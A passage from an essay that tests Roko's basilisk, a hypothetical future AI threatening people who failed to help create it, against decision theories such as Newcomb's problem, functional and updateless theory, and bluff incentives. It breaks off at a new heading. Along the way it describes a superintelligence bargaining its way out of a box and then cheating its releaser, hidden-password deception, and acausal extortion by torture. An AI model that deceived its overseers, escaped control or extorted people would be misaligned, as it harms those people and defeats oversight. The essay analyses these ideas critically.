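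Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that quantum effects always prevent time travel. Bermudez and Leonhardt (2026), in *Optical time travel*, propose testing this with pulses of light in a loop of optical fibre. According to their calculations, a pulse could leave the device before it had entered, but only if light already in the loop matched the incoming pulse precisely. Quantum noise would grow exponentially with each trip around the loop. They conclude that the laws of physics forbid perfect time travel but allow an imperfect kind. Their device is an optical analogy, though, and wouldn't let a superintelligence travel back to 2026.

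Hawking also saw evidence for his conjecture in the fact that "we have not been invaded by hordes of tourists from the future". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak argument against time travel in general. Trips might be rare or expensive, and travellers might prefer other periods.

The absence of visitors from the future is a better argument against a visiting Bob, because he would have a particular reason to come to the years when people could still speed up his creation, and he couldn't stay hidden from the people he meant to threaten. If Alice starts with a 1 in 100 credence that a time-travelling Bob will target her, and thinks such a Bob would have had a 90% chance of contacting her by now, his absence should lower her credence to about 1 in 1,000. She learns nothing from this about a Bob who stays in his own time and punishes a copy of her.

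Visitors may also be absent because nobody can travel back to a time before the time machine exists, a limit the encyclopedia notes in existing proposals from physics. If so, Alice should not expect to see Bob even if he will one day travel in time. But the same limit protects her, because a machine first built in 2070 can't take him to 2026. He could use it only to threaten people alive after it was built.

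Branching time also weakens the evidence, since the branch Bob leaves may never have had a visitor. An Alice in that branch will see nobody, no matter how many other Alices he threatens. But he has not threatened her, and she cannot respond to a visit that didn't happen in her branch.

Alice also doesn't need to help now in case Bob arrives tomorrow, because he could make his demand when he arrived and she could decide then. He might punish her for not helping before he came, but that wouldn't change what she had already done, just as punishing her in 2060 wouldn't.

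## How a later agent might influence an earlier one without causing anything

Without time travel, nothing Bob does in 2060 can cause Alice to help him in 2026. But some philosophers and AI researchers think an agent can have a reason to do something because of how other people predicted its choice. If they are right, Bob might have a reason to punish Alice that backward reasoning leaves out, and premise 3 might be true after all.

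### Newcomb's problem and the identical prisoners

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that started this dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, you face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected you to take only that box. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

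*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about Newcomb's problem. One is to compare how well people who make each choice tend to do. Someone who takes only the opaque box has a 99% chance of finding the million, so her expected winnings are $990,000. Someone who takes both usually finds the opaque box empty, and her expected winnings are $11,000. The other way is to notice that the million is either there or not, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more in either case.

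With these sums, people who take one box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) produces the same conflict. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever her twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. But the two reason in the same way, so if that argument persuades them, both defect and get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000.

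David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The twin doesn't have to match your choice every time, either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers an opponent who will make the same choice as you 90% of the time. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 3, and cooperating alone 0, then cooperating with this opponent yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

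None of this requires anyone to affect the past. Schmidt argued in 1998 that a highly accurate predictor is best understood as a case of backward causation, but *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds no backward causation, in the ordinary sense, in Schmidt's scenario.

In the basilisk story, Alice is the predictor and Bob is the agent whose choice she predicts. Her help corresponds to the $1 million, because Bob gets it only if she expects him to punish a refusal. The 5 he would lose by punishing her corresponds to the $1,000 that a person who takes one box gives up.

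### The rival theories

Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, recommends taking both boxes and defecting against the twin. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the academic standard.

According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An agent who follows it takes one box and cooperates. But her choices can look odd in other cases. The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined a world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them lung cancer. Someone who decides to smoke learns that she probably has the lesion. On the standard evidential view, she should abstain, even though abstaining won't protect her from cancer.

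Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which it is right both to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. His timeless decision theory was an attempt to use a difference between the two cases, which is that the predictor works out your decision from an accurate model of you and the lesion does not. The agent is supposed to choose as though she were settling the result of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or accurately models it.

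The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do in each situation she might encounter. She follows the policy that had the highest expected value before she observed anything, no matter what she later observes.

In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 plus 1,048 because both compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the agent's function had a different output, the prediction would be different too.

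A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows why it matters whether an agent is updateless. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor put $1 million in the other if and only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If both are full, causal and evidential agents take both, because they can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 would give them no further evidence that it is there. Updateless and functional agents leave the $1,000. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate that agents who would take both can expect about $11,000, while agents who would leave the $1,000 can expect $990,010.

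### What Bob should do after a refusal

When Bob reads in the records that Alice refused, he already knows the outcome his choice was supposed to influence, like someone looking into a transparent box.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he leaves Alice alone, as backward reasoning predicts. If he follows evidential decision theory, he has no more reason to punish her once he knows that she refused, because punishing her is no longer evidence that she helped. Before he looked at the records, learning that he was the kind of agent who punishes could have been good news, because it would suggest that Alice had foreseen this and helped.

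An updateless Bob reasons as if he did not know whether Alice helped. Let *h* be the chance that Alice helps if his policy is to punish refusals, and *k* the chance if his policy is never to punish. He gains 50 when she helps and loses 5 when he punishes her.

| Bob's theory | What he evaluates | Value of punishing | Value of not punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The effects of each act, given the refusal | −5 | 0 |
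| Evidential | Each act as news, given the refusal | −5 | 0 |
| Updateless or functional | Each policy, ignoring the refusal | 50*h* − 5(1 − *h*) | 50*k* |

If Alice can tell exactly what Bob's policy is and gives in only if he would punish her, *h* is 1 and *k* is 0, so punishing is worth 50 to him and sparing her is worth nothing. As long as *k* is 0, punishing is the better policy whenever *h* is above 1/11. But if Bob's policy makes no difference to Alice, *h* and *k* are equal, and a policy of punishing gains him nothing and sometimes loses him 5.

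So an updateless Bob could punish a woman who had already refused, even knowing he would lose by it, because the policy looked worthwhile before he took her refusal into account. Punishing only a few refusals, and those very severely, could not make a causal Bob's threat credible, but it would reduce an updateless Bob's losses from the policy.

Timeless decision theory is harder to classify because Yudkowsky never finished it. In LessWrong's account of the basilisk, a Bob who follows this theory can make the threat. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent who chooses for every copy of her decision procedure but still takes her observations into account. She cooperates with her twin but takes both transparent boxes. If Bob reasoned this way, he would take Alice's refusal as given and leave her alone.

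Being updateless isn't enough by itself. In the analysis by MacDermott and colleagues, an updateless agent who considers only physical effects leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box, because the predictor examined a disposition she already had. But the same agent defects against her twin, because her policy has no physical effect on the twin's. Bob's case is more like the one with the twin, since he did not exist when Alice made her prediction. He needs to ignore the refusal and also take into account a connection with Alice that is not an effect of anything he does.

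An evidential Bob could try to get the same result by committing himself before he reads the records. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evidential agents will sometimes pay to avoid information for this reason. But Bob would have to commit before he knew who had helped to create him, and a superintelligence would probably learn that early.

### When Alice can read Bob's program

The case for a punishing Bob is clearest when Alice knows his source code. Suppose his program takes a history as input and outputs either "punish" or "spare". In 2026, Alice works out what it will output for a history in which she refused.

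If Bob's program follows causal decision theory, it will spare Alice. She sees this and refuses, so according to LessWrong, Bob could not blackmail her even if she understood him perfectly.

Now suppose the program looks for the best policy and takes into account that Alice is doing the same calculation in 2026. If the answer were "spare", she would have found that and refused to help, and Bob would get 0. If the answer were "punish", she would have found that and helped, and he would get 50. The program therefore produces "punish". Alice follows the same steps on paper, reaches the same answer and helps. When Bob's builders switch him on decades later, he finds that she helped and has no reason to punish anyone.

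Alice's calculation and Bob's agree because they are the same calculation. But the result also depends on how Alice would respond. If she would refuse no matter what she found, "punish" is worth −5 to Bob and "spare" is worth 0, so the program outputs "spare". Whether it would be wise for her to refuse unconditionally is a separate question from whether Bob can have a reason to punish.

Most people who worry about the basilisk reason loosely, without working through anybody's source code. They may think that powerful machines will want to exist and will be ruthless about it. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A predictor who goes by nationality can then do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. An agent following functional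 decision theory would treat this as only a statistical link, like the one between smoking and the lesion, and take both boxes.

MacAskill meant this as a criticism, because the appeal of taking one box does not seem to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast. In Bob's case it helps Alice, because a Bob who follows functional decision theory has no reason to punish someone who guessed at his behavior from general impressions of machines. Probably no one alive knows enough about Bob to make a better prediction.

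MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever ours has none, and leaves it out wherever ours has one. It may be calculating something different, or the same thing in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), by the LessWrong user Heighn, replies that the two calculators depend on a shared calculation in either case. That seems right for calculators, but it is much less clear how the reply applies to a person's rough idea of a mind that nobody has designed yet.

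If Bob's function in fact produces "spare", then supposing that it produces "punish" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as that 6,288 plus 1,048 is 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that functional decision theory has no satisfactory general account of what would follow from such a supposition. They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is less hopeful, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Until someone provides such an account, the theory gives clear answers about exact copies and very good predictors, but uncertain ones about Alice.

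### Paying for a policy that has failed

Even if the connection between them is real, it can seem perverse for Bob to give up 5 when he knows he will get nothing for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this kind of behaviour with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential agents know they will keep the money once they are safe, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die. A functional agent would pay, so the driver usually takes her to the city.

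The general argument is that if it would have been rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave as though you had. This would solve the timing problem with Bob's commitment, because he could do what he would have committed himself to do. It may also be the best reading of Roko's remark that the agent "may have precommitted".

But the hitchhiker pays after she has received what her policy was meant to get her, whereas Bob would be carrying out his policy after it had failed. MacAskill describes a case closer to Bob's. You must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You can see the bomb, and she has left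 a note in which she says she predicted Right.

A functional agent takes Left and burns to death. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most. Bob breaks the same rule if he punishes Alice, though he loses only 5.

Heighn replies that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb there. They save $100 in nearly all of a trillion trillion cases and die in one. Abram Demski, a researcher who replied to MacAskill's essay, explains that an agent following updateless theory maximizes expected utility using the probabilities that held before it saw anything. On this view, a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and the theory should be judged on how agents do across the whole setup.

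Both sides describe the case correctly but disagree about what a theory of choice is supposed to assess. MacAskill proposes assessing acts and dispositions separately. It can be good to be an agent who keeps to a policy, even if some of the resulting acts are irrational. That seems the more natural description of Bob if he punishes Alice. But it wouldn't protect her, because a machine with a firm disposition to punish would do so whether or not philosophers considered the act rational.

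### A Bob who already exists

By the time Bob can punish anyone, he already exists, which is what the threat was meant to achieve. His creation is settled, whereas someone looking at a million dollars in a transparent box could still fail to pick it up.

The LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* presents the human version of this puzzle. You may take one or both of two boxes that each contain $100. Before choosing, you learn that a god called Prometheus created you from a blueprint, using only blueprints of people he expected to take one box. If you would leave $1,000 behind for the sake of a million dollars you can already see, perhaps you should leave $100 behind for the sake of having been created.

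Several commenters thought this went too far. One proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. The commenter would take the money, and pointed out that anyone who can make the choice already exists.

Bob can reason in the same way. If Alice's help was essential and she refused, Bob never exists and can't punish her. If he exists anyway, her help was not essential, and her refusal only delayed him. He may owe his existence to other people who gave in to the threat, but he could only punish people whose help he turned out not to need.

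An updateless Bob would answer that he should not take his existence for granted when he chooses a policy. In some possible histories, Alice helps because she foresees punishment, and he arrives earlier. To act on this, he has to accept a loss in his own history for gains in others. He may get something for his 5 if those other histories are real, as they would be under the many-worlds interpretation, and he cares what happens in them. If they are only possibilities, he gives up the 5 for an advantage that nobody receives.

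Schwarz tests this reasoning with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, his father would probably have had no children, and the man would not exist. Someone in his position who follows functional decision theory therefore has children and is miserable, while someone who follows causal decision theory stays childless and enjoys his life.

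In Heighn's numerical version of the example, a childless life is worth $1,000,000, life with children is worth $100,000, and the father's choice matches the son's 99% of the time. The functional son values having children at 0.99 × $100,000, or $99,000, and not having them at 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The causal son treats his father's choice as settled and compares $100,000 with $1,000,000.

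Heighn argues that this comparison is unfair because the father follows functional decision theory in both cases. In Heighn's revised version, each father uses the same decision procedure as his son. Sons who follow functional decision theory then live miserably, while sons who follow causal decision theory almost never exist. A commenter objected that the son who is deciding already exists, so the claim that functional decision theory wins makes sense only if he should care how many branches of reality contain him. Heighn answered that the son's decision procedure may run twice, first in his father and then in him, and that if its output is not to have children, the son never exists.

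A later contribution to the exchange, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, argues that being rational is sometimes a disadvantage if someone has rigged the world against rational people, so the two sides have no agreed test. Schwarz observes that which kind of agent does better depends on how one measures success. Functional agents may do better over a lifetime because they get into fewer bad situations, while causal agents do better once they are in one.

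The objection that Bob already exists is stronger than the same objection about the son. The son's father really did use the same procedure, while Bob has only Alice's idea of him, and he knows that the policy he is considering did not work in her case.

### Which theory a superintelligence would use

Premise 3 is a prediction about what Bob would do, so it depends on how he came to make decisions as he does. He might be built to punish Alice even if doing so is irrational, and if it is rational, he still might not reason his way to it.

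Suppose Bob starts as a causal reasoner. He may well decide to change, because if people will read his program from tomorrow onwards and deal only with agents that keep their promises, rewriting himself today will cause them to treat him better. But this reason applies only to predictions people make after the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent who can modify herself should give up causal reasoning for future dilemmas but keep using it for those already under way. A rewrite in 2060 can't have caused a prediction Alice made in 2026. The new Bob might carry out threats against people who studied his program in 2061, but he would have no reason to punish Alice.

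Yudkowsky and Soares regard this division between past and future as a defect. They think agents who follow a correct theory of rational choice should have reason to keep using it, but causal decision theory gives agents reason to replace it as soon as they can. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency. Whether or not it is a defect, the criticism doesn't give Bob, if he follows causal decision theory, any motive to extend the change to Alice.

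A better reply is that Bob may never have been a causal reasoner. If he had already adopted an updateless theory by the time he became superintelligent, he would see no reason to switch to causal reasoning. The argument about self-modification shows only that Bob would not arrive at a policy of punishing Alice by starting from causal reasoning and improving on it. Someone would have to design him with a different theory, or he would have to pick one up in training. Learning about updateless decision theory wouldn't be enough, since some people understand it and still reject it.

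Even if a causal reasoner wanted to exist in more possible worlds, that would not change his mind, because he would still consider only what his acts cause in those worlds.

Developers might deliberately design how an AI makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people who build very capable systems need to understand what good decisions are, and that neither causal nor evidential theory is adequate. Schwarz would rather build a causal agent and adjust what it cares about. For example, a causal agent with a strong sense of pride would resist blackmail because giving in would hurt. MacAskill expects that the best procedure for a real agent would be a collection of rules of thumb, since no one could constantly do the calculations these theories require.

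There is a little evidence about present AI systems. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues created a benchmark of Newcomb-like questions for language models. One section has 130 questions about attitudes, whose answers can agree with evidential theory only, causal theory only, both or neither. Researchers have since used the benchmark to study Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before and after training the model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself.

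In each round of training, the researchers collected 16 of the model's answers to the same dilemma, scored each by how it would do against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. An answer that cooperates can never beat that average, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the benchmark, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way.

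Two other models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chose functional decision theory all 100 times the researchers asked them. So a system like today's could come to favour a theory under which punishing Alice is at least conceivable, though ordinary competition with copies of itself might push it the other way. But choosing a theory by name is very different from acting on it, and even if Bob sincerely followed functional decision theory, he would punish Alice only if her decision had depended on his.

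## Whether a person can tell a real threat from a bluff

If Alice's decision did not depend on what Bob would really do, he does best by bluffing, which means getting her to believe in a punishment he will never carry out. If she helps, he gets his 50, and if she refuses, he keeps the 5 that punishing her would have used up. Human bluffers have to say something, and other people may catch them lying, but Bob can stay silent because Alice comes to fear the punishment on her own, decades before he exists.

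Premise 4 rules out a successful bluff by assuming that Alice would not expect Bob to punish her unless he was actually going to. This is true by construction when she can read his program, but it is much harder to see how it could be true of someone who has only read about him on a forum.

### Yudkowsky's 2014 argument

In a 2014 comment that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky argued that even if some theory of choice gave Bob a reason to follow through, the basilisk would face another obstacle, because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires each player to know a great deal about the other.

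In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best when the other player cooperates, expecting her to do the same, and she defects. The other player therefore needs strong grounds for thinking that she won't. In the basilisk story, Bob "defects" by letting people believe in the torture and then not torturing anyone. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might manage to trust each other if they had detailed knowledge of each other and were both keen to cooperate. But he wrote that there is "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed" to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to arrange it.

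The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is imperfect, but the difference favours Yudkowsky's conclusion. A prisoner suffers if the other one secretly defects, so she has reason to find out what the other will do. In Parfit's desert, too, the hitchhiker who means to pay wants the driver to be good at detecting lies. Alice, however, does better if she can't read Bob and refuses, because he then gains nothing by punishing her and she ends up with 0. She ends up with −10 if she can read him and gives in when he is serious. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would work to acquire knowledge whose main effect was to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out his threats.

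He also wrote that there were further obstacles, which he would not discuss in case his stated reasoning was flawed. Readers cannot evaluate obstacles he did not describe, so they have to judge the case by the reasoning he published.

### How much Alice's choice would have to vary

The argument can be made exact with the numbers already in use. Let *h*₁ be the chance that Alice helps if Bob is disposed to punish refusals, and *h*₀ the chance that she helps if he is not. (These are the *h* and *k* of the earlier comparison of Bob's policies.) As a policy, punishing pays only if the extra help it brings Bob is worth more than he loses by punishing the refusals that still occur:

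(*h*₁ − *h*₀) × 50 > (1 − *h*₁) × 5.

Rearranging this, *h*₁ has to be greater than (1 + 10*h*₀)/11.

| Chance that Alice helps a Bob who would not punish (*h*₀) | Break-even chance that she helps one who would (*h*₁) | Difference required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

If Alice would help a harmless Bob one time in a hundred, she would have to be ten times as likely to help a dangerous Bob before he gained by being dangerous. The required difference is smaller if she is already likely to help, since Bob then has fewer refusals to punish. But some difference is always necessary, because if she can't tell a dangerous Bob from a harmless one, *h*₁ equals *h*₀ and the left side of the inequality is zero. Even if Alice were so frightened that she would help 99 times in 100 whatever Bob was like, he would have no reason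 to punish her the other time.

Fear of punishment is easy to confuse with the ability to tell a real threat from a bluff, because both make Alice more likely to help. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 essay by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, asks why people would need to understand Bob at all, and suggests that torture might be worth the resources if it slightly raises the chance that they cooperate. But belief in torture raises that chance whether or not any torture follows. Bob should count only the increase he gets from being a real punisher instead of a supposed one, and a slight increase may not be enough to justify punishing. For example, if *h*₀ is 0.01 and *h*₁ is 0.04, punishing gains him 1.5 in extra help and loses him 4.8 in punishments.

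Bob could punish less often, but the rarer the punishment, the more he resembles a Bob who never punishes anyone. If he threatens a harm of a million and carries it out after only about one refusal in 100,000, his average loss per refusal is around 0.00005, and *h*₁ would have to exceed *h*₀ by only about one in a million. This looks like a serious weakness in the bluff argument, because it is hard to be sure that any two things in human psychology are independent to that precision. But Alice, in 2026, would have to distinguish a machine that will torture one refuser in 100,000 from one that will torture none.

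The inequality also shows that Alice wouldn't have to judge Bob very accurately. Suppose she has a method of predicting whether Bob will be a punisher, and she helps when it predicts that he will. Suppose also that the method is equally reliable for both kinds of Bob. With Bob's original loss of 5, punishing is worthwhile for him if the method is right more than about 52.4% of the time. Newcomb's predictor likewise needs to do only slightly better than chance. So if Yudkowsky meant that Alice would need near-certainty about Bob, he set the requirement too high. But she can't do better than chance if all the evidence available to her would look the same whichever kind of Bob was coming.

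### Guessing about a machine

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, tells a parable about this kind of guess. You hold the key to a box containing a superintelligence that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. You are considering letting it out in return for half the universe. You don't really understand how it thinks, but it seems to you like an agent that keeps its bargains, so you put the chance that it will keep this one at 50%. That gives you an expected quarter of the universe, which sounds better than anything the next machine is likely to leave you, so you open the box.

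Long after you let the machine out of its box, it considers whether you would have kept the box shut if it had been planning to cheat you. You would have opened it anyway, because you were guessing and a machine that planned to cheat would have looked the same to you. So it keeps the half it promised you and makes twice as many paperclips as it would have if it had kept its word.

Soares was warning people who hope to trade with a dangerous AI, but his reasoning applies equally to threats. If Alice thinks it over, puts the chance of punishment at 50% and decides to help, she is also guessing. Her estimate may be reasonable given what she knows, but it didn't come from Bob's disposition, and he can see that.

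Soares also considers an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An agent who cooperates with her twin will defect against the rock, because the rock does the same thing whatever she does. Like the rock, a person who would help any imaginable Bob does the same thing whatever Bob does.

One exception might help the basilisk. Suppose the agent meets rocks only a tenth of the time, and the other players she meets can tell how she would treat a rock and will cooperate only if she would treat it well. Then she should cooperate with rocks too. Similarly, Bob might punish people who couldn't read him if doing so influenced others who could. Soares answers that a clever machine need not treat the two groups alike. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that only a very capable reader would understand, keep its word to anyone able to find the password,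 and cheat everyone else. Other superintelligences would still know how it would treat them.

Bob could use the same device and punish only those who could read his intentions and still refused. If people who can read him give in to real threats, they will have helped him, and he will have almost nobody to punish. Alice can't read him, so this policy doesn't apply to her, and Bob has no motive to correct her ignorance after the fact.

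### Tom and Egbert

The LessWrong commenter Mitchell Porter uses an example in which the parties know even less about each other. Tom is an AI that people have built on Earth. Egbert is a superintelligence elsewhere in the multiverse that has had no contact with Earth. For unfathomable reasons, Egbert has decided to make a trillion simulations of an AI called Tom. The real Tom comes to suspect that Egbert exists and wonders whether to obey it.

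Porter asks how Tom could know that Egbert exists or what it wants. The trillion simulations give Tom reason to worry that he is one of them, but they don't answer either question. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, there can be an ordinary reason to believe the predictor is accurate. If you are a program and she has a copy of you, she can predict your choice by running the copy.

Another user replied that Tom could work out what Egbert wanted from hints, as people do with someone who isn't being candid. Porter answered that no hints can reach the Tom on Earth, because nothing passes between him and Egbert. Hints can't reach a simulated Tom either, if he is to remain an exact match for the original. A Tom who did receive hints would know that he was in a simulation and at the mercy of whoever ran it, so he would face a present danger and no longer need to reason about a distant one.

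Alice and Bob are better connected than Tom and Egbert because they share a planet and a history. By 2060 Bob may have Alice's letters, her bank records and everything she ever posted about him, and he could become extremely good at predicting her. But the threat only works if her choice depends on his disposition, and that requires her to have information about him. Making Bob more intelligent would not give her any.

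She can try to imagine Bob, but the Bob she imagines will be based on what she already believes. If she isn't sure whether the real Bob will punish people, she can imagine one who does and one who doesn't, but this won't help her work out which to expect. A LessWrong commenter makes this argument about any attempt to learn from distant minds by simulating them. The reply in that discussion is that thinking can settle some questions without new observations; for example, a person who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi can calculate it.

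That reply is correct but incomplete. If Bob's decision followed from a few simple principles and Alice knew them, she could calculate it in the same way. The best argument for the basilisk is that she does know them.

### Whether rough knowledge is enough

The LessWrong user Horosphere makes that case in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which appeared on 26 April 2026. Some months earlier, Horosphere had asked the forum for a single, reasonably clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion, and did not think the long discussion that followed had really supplied one.

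The usual reply to worried readers is that no human can simulate a superintelligence. Raemon argues in an essay that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as simulating it, and that a real deal with one would require at least a planet-sized brain. Horosphere answers that nearly all of a superintelligence's mind is irrelevant to whether it tortures anyone. In this view, the decision depends on a short argument about whether the threat would help it to exist, and humans can follow that argument.

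Raemon's own essay offers some support for this. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that distant agents would seldom bother to simulate each other, because short proofs about what each would agree to take far less computation. One of the logical results he relies on can be proved in six lines. An anxious commenter said this made the idea scarier, understandably, because if a few lines of logic can replace a simulation, lacking the computing power to run one is not much protection.

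However, a short proof that Bob will punish still needs a true premise about how he decides. Alice can work out that he will punish if his decision is the output of a certain simple calculation and that calculation favours punishment, but reasoning alone can't tell her that the calculation is all that determines his decision. Suppose she knows that one step in Bob's program adds 6,288 to 1,048. She can be certain that the step gives 7,336, but if later steps do something else with the total, she may have no idea what appears on the screen.

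Bob's later step could be to ask whether Alice was able to tell if he would stop reasoning once he had worked out that the threat would bring him help. If she wasn't, he spares her and saves 5. Her simple version of his reasoning gives the same result whether or not he takes this step.

Horosphere anticipates a version of this, in which Bob runs the human-sized argument in a sealed-off part of his mind, reaches the conclusion "punish", and then discards it. Horosphere concedes that, on an evidential theory, he might get the benefit of having thought the argument through without hurting anyone. On a functional theory, however, the reasoning Alice follows must be the same reasoning that determines what Bob does, so if he can correctly discard its conclusion, she was wrong to find it sound.

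This seems to me less a defence of the threat than a restatement of the condition it must meet, and that condition probably fails.

Alice's short argument is sound only if punishing is worthwhile, which requires her choice to track what Bob will really do. She can't establish this link by assuming her argument is the same as his.

In the earlier discussion, Horosphere compared predicting a superintelligence to predicting Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can foresee its exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can expect it to give up a pawn sooner than a queen. Another user replied that people understand chess well and have watched many games, but have no comparable theory of how superintelligences bargain. The general facts that Alice can reasonably expect of Bob, such as that he values existing and dislikes waste, also don't help her detect a bluff, because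 they are true of a bluffer too. Similarly, a beginner who knows what the pieces are worth can expect Stockfish to protect its queen, but can't tell whether the pawn it has just offered is a trap.

Horosphere also suggested that the basilisk might be a focal point, Schelling's term for an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Roko's version of the threat is simple and notorious, so perhaps humans and machines would both arrive at it. Other users doubted that anyone knows what would stand out to a superintelligence, and thought that an idea's fame among humans would have very little effect on which machines get built. Horosphere accepted the second point, but thought that fame might still affect what a superintelligence chose to do.

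Focal points work for the two friends because each wants to be where the other is. Bob, however, wants Alice to comply without having to carry out his threat. She might infer from the story's fame what he wants her to do, but not whether he would bother to punish her if she didn't.

It is harder to say how confident one should be that Alice's choice is independent of Bob's. A participant in the earlier discussion recalled someone asking Soares whether a superintelligence could really get the relevant chance below one in 10²⁴, and Soares answering, "Flatly: yes." That is extraordinary confidence, and nothing in the inequality justifies a particular figure. But those who think the dependence is real have not yet described how the difference between the two Bobs could reach Alice, and without such an account, a tiny probability is no better supported than zero.

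### Threateners who would be easier to read

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question that a newcomer posted on LessWrong, tries to avoid the problem by changing who makes the threat. In this version, the threat comes from an alien of ordinary intelligence who controls an obedient superintelligence. A human might be able to model the alien, because its mind is much simpler than the machine's.

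A simpler mind is easier to model, but its simplicity doesn't remove the incentive to bluff. Poker players have the same kind of mind as their opponents and can see their faces, yet they still lose money to bluffs. People living now can't observe a future superintelligence, and they can imagine it carrying out the torture it threatened as easily as they can imagine it deciding not to bother.

The proposal is more troubling if the controller is a person alive today. Suppose Alice has worked for years with the head of an AI company and knows him to be vindictive. If he will one day control Bob, her opinion of him may depend on the traits that will determine his actions, and she could well be right more than 52.4% of the time. This is the most realistic way for premise 4 to be true. But he could also threaten her in person, which would make him a human extortionist using Bob as an unusually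 powerful weapon.

The bluff argument also doesn't apply to a Bob who would punish out of spite, since he would hurt Alice whether or not she could have foreseen it. But the reasoning about incentives gives her no grounds to expect such a Bob.

Better knowledge may come with time. One commenter on Raemon's essay agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that advanced AIs may understand one another well enough that the argument against it no longer holds. An engineer examining Bob's design in 2059 might also know far more about him than Alice does in 2026. Soares doubts that inspecting a mass of numbers that nobody fully understands would be enough, since a deceptive machine could give the same impression. If the engineer did understand Bob well enough to be sure that he would punish people, Soares would advise using that understanding to build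 a different machine.

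## Refusing every threat as a policy

Even if premise 4 holds and Alice can tell whether Bob would really punish her, a policy of refusing can serve her better than giving in, contrary to premise 5. If Bob knows that she would refuse whatever he planned, he has no motive to threaten her, and she ends up with 0 instead of −10.

Governments reason this way about kidnappers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists. A government that has announced such a policy would lose credibility by paying, so its refusal is easier to believe. Paying also encourages other people to make threats, so giving in may do much more harm than the loss of the ransom alone.

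Bob might punish Alice despite her policy. She should still refuse if the chance of this, *q*, is below the original threshold of one in ten. A firm policy of refusing can lower *q*, which the original calculation treated as fixed.

### Mechanical blackmail

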